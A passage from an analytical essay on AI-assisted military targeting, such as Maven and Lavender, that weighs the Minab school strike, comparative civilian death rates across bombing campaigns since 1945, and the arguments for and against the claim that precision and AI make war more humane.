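President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, which it isn't known to possess. Within about a week, an initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then raised the investigation to a higher level, and investigators interviewed service members who had taken part.

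In June Trump cited the investigation when he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month CNN reported that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By late November the Pentagon had still not released any findings.

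The Pentagon committed itself to the software before the inquiry had reported its findings. In March, the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", a status that gives it long-term funding and extends it across the armed forces. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for command and control that uses AI. The Pentagon may have had good military reasons for the decision, since the war was three weeks old and almost every strike relied on the system. But it made the decision without telling the public whether Maven had played any part in the deadliest known error of the campaign.

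Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" under which, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would suspend the system for similar missions, explain the system's role in public, and have outsiders review the data and the approvals. The idea comes from software companies that stop releasing new features once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. A commander would object that switching off a targeting system during a war could endanger his own forces, and that the staff might go back to using the same files by hand. The second objection is serious if the fault at Minab lay in the files. That objection applies less to the review and the public explanation, which don't require suspending the software. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence the choice of targets, but it contains no automatic pause.

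### Judgements by late 2026

In January 2026, before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July, according to Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

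Israeli officers said that in Gaza they lowered the software's threshold when they ran short of names. Commanders can keep adding to a list of militants by accepting weaker evidence and lower ranks, but a list of missile sites, air bases and headquarters runs out unless they start counting other things as military. Cooper's report suggests that, at least by July, the Americans had run out of things in Iran that they were willing to call targets. O'Connor notes that American commanders had faced the same shortage in Korea and Afghanistan, long before AI, so faster software may only have brought it on sooner.

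The war continued after the targets ran out, and in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Khamenei's son had taken his place. Trump and Vice President JD Vance both acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury". He said that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible, and that the systems can't assess whether hitting them will achieve anything. He also expected mistakes, because officers have so little time to review each target. The former officials cited in O'Connor's article mostly thought that the software had done what its makers built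 it to do, although the article's title blames AI for betraying the war. The disappointment came from an older belief, held by Mitchell and the Air Corps Tactical School in the 1920s and 1930s, that hitting enough of the right places will make an enemy give in.

Feldstein's criticism concerns whether a campaign achieves its political aim, while the argument over Minab concerns mistakes that kill civilians, such as the destruction of a school. Either failure can occur without the other. Iran's ambassador to the UN combined the two in November when he told the Security Council that the use of AI as an instrument of aggression raised the risk of both escalation and civilian deaths. Lewis discussed only error. In his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and a tool that copies the way the military already works will make those errors faster.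 He thought it mattered less whether a person or a machine had made the decision than whether anybody checked the result afterwards.

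## What the cases show about AI and humane war

Lewis's concern about whether anybody checks the result of a strike also applies to whole campaigns. The table compares the main campaigns and gives a death rate only where both the deaths and the number of strikes, sorties or targets are known.

| Campaign | Guided share | Scale | Civilian deaths (who counted) | Death rate | Main known cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
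| Germany, Second World War | almost none | 1.4 million tons | about 300,000 (Strategic Bombing Survey) | none | bombing of cities |
| Hanoi, December 1972 | small | no strike count | 1,318 (North Vietnam) | none | B-52 raids |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1991 | 8% by weight | about 40,000 attack sorties | 2,500–3,000 (Human Rights Watch) | 6–8 per 100 sorties | bombs in towns, with about a tenth of the deaths at Amiriyah |
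| Yugoslavia, 1999 | about a third | 10,484 strike sorties | 488–527 (Human Rights Watch) | 5 per 100 sorties | attacks on convoys and supposed troops |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% | 29,199 weapons | about 7,300 (Iraq Body Count) | none | ground and air attacks together |
| Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | nearly all | 34,790 strikes | 8,264–13,360 (Airwars); 1,475 (coalition) | 24–38 or 4 per 100 strikes | civilians indoors whom nobody had detected |
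| Yemen, Saudi-led, 2015–22 | mixed | about 25,000 raids | nearly 9,000 (Yemen Data Project) | 36 per 100 raids | no breakdown |
| Somalia, two years before Maven | nearly all | 64 strikes | at least 25 (Shabibi) | 39 per 100 strikes | unknown |
| Somalia, two years after | nearly all | 153 strikes | at least 79 (Shabibi) | 52 per 100 strikes | unknown |
| Gaza, to 10 November 2023 | about 55% | 15,000 targets | 11,078, fighters included (Gaza health ministry) | 74 per 100 targets | strikes on homes |
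| Yemen, American, 2025 | nearly all | about 1,000 strikes | at least 224 (Airwars); 153 (Pentagon) | 22 or 15 per 100 strikes | a port and a detention centre |
| Iran, first month, 2026 | no figure | 13,000 targets | more than 170 at two sites (UN investigators) | none | wrong target at Minab |

About 5 civilians died per 100 sorties over Yugoslavia, where a third of the weapons were guided, and at least 24 died per 100 strikes against Islamic State, where nearly all were guided. The campaigns differ in too many other ways for these rates to show whether guided weapons made bombing more or less deadly for civilians.

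NATO's rate is per weapon, while the rate for the coalition against Islamic State is per strike, and each strike used about 3.7 weapons on average. If NATO had grouped its 23,614 weapons in the same way, it would have made about 6,400 strikes and killed about 8 civilians per 100 strikes, which closes only a small part of the gap. Location probably explains more of it, because the heaviest bombing of Islamic State fell on Mosul and Raqqa while residents were trapped inside. The rates also ignore bomb weight, so a 2,000-pound bomb on a block of flats counts the same as a small missile fired at a car. The totals for Gaza and for Iraq in 2003 include people killed in ground fighting.

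A comparison of death rates can reverse depending on who does the counting. By the coalition's figure, the war against Islamic State had a slightly lower death rate than the bombing of Yugoslavia. By Airwars' figure, its rate was five to eight times as high as Yugoslavia's. In Somalia, Airwars counts at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007, while the American military accepts five. Independent groups also disagree with each other. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* reports 213 people killed by American strikes between December 2023 and May 2025, fewer than Airwars' minimum for seven weeks of that period.

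The share of bombs that are guided therefore predicts little by itself about deaths per strike. Better evidence that guidance spares people comes from attacks on the same target with different bombs. For example, the United States attacked the Paul Doumer bridge with far fewer bombs in 1972, using guided ones, than it had in 1967 with unguided ones.

### What supporters of military AI expect

People hoped that better weapons would make bombing humane even before bombers existed. At the Hague conference of 1899, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. According to HistoryNet, an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded the other powers to limit the ban to five years. He hoped that future bombs would "localize at important points the destruction of life and property" and shorten wars.

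The United States made a similar argument at UN talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018. Its paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* urged governments to encourage innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. The paper suggests that AI could search surveillance video for civilians whom commanders had missed, help commanders avoid mistaking civilians for fighters, and produce better collateral damage estimates more often. It also recommends smaller warheads and munitions that disarm themselves.

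The paper's "famous case study" of accuracy is the Thanh Hoa bridge. The bridge is good evidence that guidance reduces aiming error, but it has no bearing on whether AI can recognise a civilian, because everyone knew where the bridge was and what it carried. The paper describes the gains from guided weapons as established, but it describes only what AI "could" do to spot civilians and gives no example of a strike in which AI had done so. The American video project it mentions was Maven, whose software special forces in Somalia at first found useless.

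Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made a fuller case that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and would feel neither anger nor fear. He said it could also combine information from many sensors, including radar that sees through walls, and report soldiers who commit crimes. Arkin thought machines could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of interpreting new information only in ways that fit existing beliefs. He blamed this habit for the 1988 disaster in which the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner.

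Khan found the same habit in the Pentagon's files on Islamic State. One team, for example, mistook reflections at what was probably a cotton gin for exploding munitions. Arkin was right about how people fail, but he attached strict conditions to his remedy. He expected robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations, "not soon and not easily", and he had in mind wars between states, not counterinsurgency. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. These conditions would exclude Gaza, Somalia and the war against Islamic State.

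Arkin was writing about armed robots that attack without further approval, whereas Lavender, the Gospel and Maven recommend targets to people. Some of the advantages he lists matter most for a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, and less for an analyst in a headquarters, who is already safe and can usually wait.

In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the broader promise that AI would lower wartime death rates by helping commanders make better decisions, "minimizing risk, error, and unnecessary bloodshed" (Fortune, 2023). That would help where deaths come from mistakes, but by the officers' account, many deaths in Gaza came from limits that commanders had set on purpose.

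Penny, Oliver and Chen (2026), three partners at Andreessen's firm, have since made the industry's case in more detail in *No Man Left Behind*. They argue that a democracy breaks its promise to its soldiers if it sends them where a machine could do the job. They imagine refighting the battle of Iwo Jima, where more than 21,000 Japanese died and 26,000 Americans were killed or wounded. In their version, drones map the tunnels, software plans the strikes, and the Marines never have to storm the beach. This is an argument about sparing American troops, and we can learn little from it about civilians, because Japan had evacuated most of the island's residents before the battle.

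They also write that because the software requires confirmation of each hit, it "cannot make the same error" as the commanders of 1945, who wrongly thought their bombardment had destroyed the defenders. But confirmation can be wrong. In 1991 the F-117 wing reported hundreds of hits that its own records put in doubt.

Serving and retired commanders usually stress speed. Joseph Votel, who led American forces in the Middle East during the battles of Mosul and Raqqa, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in selecting targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people.

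The strongest of these arguments is that AI might reduce target error, which guidance did not do. At the sites Khan's team visited, nearly three quarters of the casualties came from strikes in which the military had failed to detect civilians. If software had prevented half of those casualties and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen by more than a third. The software would have needed information beyond drone video, which doesn't show a family asleep indoors. Phone signals or aid groups' records of where displaced families had moved might have helped, but only if commanders were willing to hold fire because of them.

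### Objections and replies

Jeffrey Stern objects that precision encourages the use of force. He told his interviewer in April 2026 that "we've done a lot more bombing than we would have" without the promise of precision (Stern). In Voss, Stern and Patja (2026), *‘The Warhead’ with Jeffery Stern*, he borrows the phrase "the trigger can pull the finger". He accepts that precise weapons spare civilians in some strikes, and that it is hard to prove what would have happened without them.

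Stern mentions data showing that guided weapons killed more civilians than unguided ones in the 2003 Iraq war, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The coalition used 19,948 guided weapons and 9,251 unguided ones, so guided weapons would have killed more civilians in total unless each killed, on average, less than 46% as many as an unguided one. They could have been considerably safer per weapon and still caused most of the deaths. Stern's case is stronger when it rests on particular decisions, such as the 1986 attack on Libya.

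In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn argues that when a government fights more cleanly, the public debates its methods and stops asking whether it should be fighting at all, so the war can continue indefinitely. American bombing since 2001 gives his argument some support. Airwars found that the United States had declared at least 91,340 strikes in seven conflict zones over 20 years, an average of more than 12 a day. DeCamp writes that this year's record bombing of Somalia has received virtually no coverage in the American media.

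But Somalia also shows how much the pace of strikes depends on the president. According to figures in Common Dreams, the United States made 48 strikes there in Barack Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Donald Trump, and 51 in Joe Biden's four years, or about 13 a year. Strikes became less frequent under Biden even though the weapons were no less accurate. Precision made a long, little-noticed campaign possible, but successive governments chose how intensely to fight it. The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan also lasted for years despite heavy American losses, so low casualties cannot be the only thing that prolongs a war.

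Penny and his colleagues reply to both Stern and Moyn that nobody says body armour encourages war. They think it is incoherent to leave soldiers in danger so that politicians will be more cautious. As a moral argument about soldiers, this is hard to fault. But body armour doesn't let a president attack another country without sending troops, and if such attacks become more frequent, civilians in that country suffer much of the harm. An army can protect its soldiers while its legislature sets stricter rules on when to attack.

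Maja Zehfuss, a scholar of international politics, argues in *War and the Politics of Ethics* (2018) that talk of precision gives killing moral cover. If the bombs are precise, any civilian deaths look like accidents, even when planners expected some. The political scientist Neta Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents from deaths that an organisation's routines make likely, and both from deaths that commanders foresee and accept for the sake of a military gain. Devitt (2022) applies this distinction to AI.

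The first bomb's strike on the train at Grdelica was close to an accident, because the train came into view after the bomb's release. The deaths at Tokhar resulted from how analysts looked for civilians. In Gaza, commanders reportedly decided in advance to allow up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. Better software might prevent some accidents and, if armies changed their routines to use it, some of the deaths that routines cause. It would not by itself lower the number of deaths a commander allows.

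Precision can also remove an excuse, which is the best answer to Zehfuss. After an unguided raid, an air force can say that it missed. At Minab, UN investigators could conclude that the missiles had struck the building they were aimed at, which made the failure to verify the target much harder to excuse. Critics can also hold armed forces to their claims of precision. Arkin himself notes that Human Rights Watch had come close to treating the use of guided munitions in cities as a moral obligation. But outsiders can apply this standard only if armed forces publish enough information, and the Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab.

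In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute the hope that unemotional machines will commit fewer crimes. They argue that much of the worst killing in history was orderly and methodical, and that systematic targeting wears down the moral judgement of the people involved. The Israeli officer B., who said the machine "did it coldly" and made the work easier, is close to their worst case. But he trusted the machine because he thought a grieving soldier might choose worse, which is almost exactly Arkin's argument. Both arguments could be right, because taking emotion out of targeting removes the rage behind some crimes and also the hesitation that prevents others.

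The partners at Andreessen's firm reply that leaders who order wars have never had the hesitation of a soldier who must pull the trigger, so automating the trigger changes little. That leaves out the people in between, such as an officer who approves names from a list. He neither started the war nor fires the weapon, but his hesitation can stop a strike. Devitt worries about good soldiers in systems that nudge them into agreeing with an algorithm, and calls them "cooked apples" to distinguish them from bad apples.

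Part of the problem is how little time people may have for each decision. Vision of Humanity reports that the US Army set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour in exercises with the Maven Smart System. Twenty people sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting might move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but Voss thinks that phrase could mean almost anything. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. That distinction may not hold in practice if people have only 72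 seconds for each decision.

An army can test whether human review still works. If 10% of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list were wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected about 3,700 of them. An army could audit such a list and compare the error rate with its reviewers' rejection rate. It could also add targets it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch, as airport security agencies do with images of weapons. Renic and Schwarz's concern is plausible, but nobody can say how large the effect is until armies publish such results.

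### When strikes multiply faster than they improve

If precision leads to more bombing, as Stern claims, total civilian deaths can rise even as deaths per strike fall. For example, if 100 strikes kill 100 civilians and better weapons cut deaths per strike by 70%, the same number of strikes would kill 30. But if commanders then order 400 strikes, 120 civilians would die, 20% more than before.

If deaths per strike fall by a fraction f and the number of strikes multiplies by k, total deaths change by a factor of (1 − f) × k. They stay the same when k = 1/(1 − f). Doubling the number of strikes therefore cancels a 50% reduction in deaths per strike, while cancelling a 70% reduction takes about 3.3 times as many strikes and cancelling a 90% reduction takes ten times as many. Smaller increases cancel part of the gain. For example, if deaths per strike fall by 70% and strikes double, total deaths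 fall by 40%.

None of the campaigns clearly fits the pattern of extra strikes cancelling the lives saved per strike, because no pair of comparable campaigns shows a fall in deaths per strike. In Gaza, Israel attacked about four times as many targets a day in the first weeks of the 2023 war as in 2014, and deaths per target nearly doubled, so deaths per day rose about sevenfold. In Somalia, strikes and deaths per strike both rose after Maven arrived.

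AI saved staff time in these cases. In the Army's exercises, 20 soldiers with the Maven Smart System handled as much targeting work as 2,000 people had in 2003. At that rate, a headquarters that kept all its staff could prepare a hundred times as many targets. But over Iran, the daily number of attacks was of the same order as in 1991. The supply of aircraft, bombs and worthwhile targets still limits a campaign, although commanders can increase the number of targets by lowering their standards, as Israeli officers said they did.

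Guidance itself led to something like a rebound in particular decisions. American commanders would not have attacked the power station at Lang Chi without guided weapons, and coalition aircraft could hardly have destroyed houses in Mosul to kill one or two snipers without them. The other cases fit this pattern poorly. Most of the weapons used in the 1991 war were unguided, and in December 1972 Nixon ordered the heaviest raids of the year when cloud ruled out most guided bombs.

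The effect of precision on the number of deaths also depends on what the same government would have done without guided weapons. Suppose, as an invented example, that a war kills 500 civilians with guided weapons and would have killed 5,000 without them. If the government would have fought anyway, guidance saved 4,500 people. If it would not have gone to war, guidance led to 500 deaths. Guidance therefore reduces expected deaths only if the chance that the government would have fought anyway is above 10%. The example ignores the people a war might protect, but it shows why two careful historians can study the same campaign and disagree about whether precision saved lives.

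In these cases, that chance seems to depend on how strong the government's motive is. The United States fought Iraq in 1991 with mostly unguided weapons, so it would probably have fought in 2003 without newer precision weapons too, though perhaps less confidently. Israel dropped large numbers of unguided bombs on Gaza. Governments with strong motives fight with whatever they have, and for them guidance mostly reduces harm when they choose to use it for that purpose. A government with a weaker motive is more likely to act only because the attack looks low-risk and clean. Stern's example is the 1986 attack on Libya, and some of the strikes in Somalia may be others.

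Yugoslavia is harder to classify. Bateman and Stern discuss it as perhaps the best case for precision, since NATO had a limited aim and stopped once it achieved it. But NATO governments were reluctant to send ground troops, so without guided bombs they might have bombed less accurately, invaded, or not acted against Milošević's forces in Kosovo. The comparison is simple only if they would have bombed less accurately.

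AI could produce a rebound in a different kind of war, one in which a government is already determined to bomb. A shortage of targets was one of the few things that slowed such a government. The shortage doesn't end a war, since Israel ran short of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and kept fighting for another month. But it does reduce the bombing, and software weakens that limit by finding more targets in the wars where the motive to continue is strongest.

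### How AI targeting differs from a guided bomb

The history of guided bombs is a hopeful precedent because it shows that new technology can make strikes far more accurate. It is also a warning that accuracy can encourage more strikes and draw attention away from the choice of target. The differences between guided bombs and AI affect one of these lessons more than the other.

Laser-guided bombs were steered toward aim points that people had already chosen, while AI proposes the aim points. The success of laser guidance is therefore not evidence that AI will identify targets well. The warning from these cases is stronger for AI, because software now affects both the number of strikes and the choice of victims.

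Identification errors, unlike guidance errors, are often invisible. In 1966 the engineers from Texas Instruments could walk out to a crater, measure the miss and change the bomb, and in eight drops they reduced the miss from 148 feet to 10. An analyst who mistakes a civilian for a fighter may record the death as a success, and software that learns from such records can learn the mistake. This difference weakens the hopeful precedent more than any other, because the rapid progress at Eglin depended on knowing when a bomb had missed.

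The error rate of a target list is also partly a matter of choice. Officers using Lavender could lower the threshold on a busy day to get more targets, and by their account they did, whereas no commander could get more targets out of a Paveway by making it less accurate. The warning is therefore more serious for AI than it was for the bomb, and a test at one threshold is weak evidence of how accurate a unit's list will be a month later.

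A faulty guidance kit usually sends one bomb astray, but an error in a shared database or model can put many wrong names or buildings on a list at once. Several checks failed to catch the outdated address of the Chinese embassy because they all relied on the same information. Shared systems can spread corrections just as fast, though. If an army finds that its software mistakes civil defence workers for militants, it can fix every future list, whereas retraining thousands of analysts would take months. The comparison with the bomb understates this advantage of AI, provided that somebody finds the error.

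The type of target matters too. Penny and his colleagues cite Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which drones guided by AI trained on museum aircraft helped to destroy or damage 41 bombers. A bomber has a recognisable shape that few civilian objects share. For aircraft, missile launchers and tanks, AI identification resembles the guidance problem, and the hopeful precedent applies reasonably well. But a man's shape doesn't show whether he belongs to an armed group, so software must infer it from his phone, contacts and movements, all of which can mislead.

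AI's largest advantage over the laser-guided bomb is that it can look for civilians. A laser seeker could not, but software could check each target against public records, as it might have done at Minab, and warn the officer about to approve it. So AI won't necessarily repeat the record of guided bombs. Much depends on what armies ask the makers to build. Devitt points out that if engineers spend most of their time on classifying military targets and little on protected sites, the system will be poor at noticing the people it should spare.

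In 1967 the US Air Force could set precise requirements for the laser-guided bomb because its officials had seen the trials. None of the armed forces in these campaigns has published a comparable requirement for how often its software may mistake a civilian for a fighter, or how many civilians it must detect before a strike.
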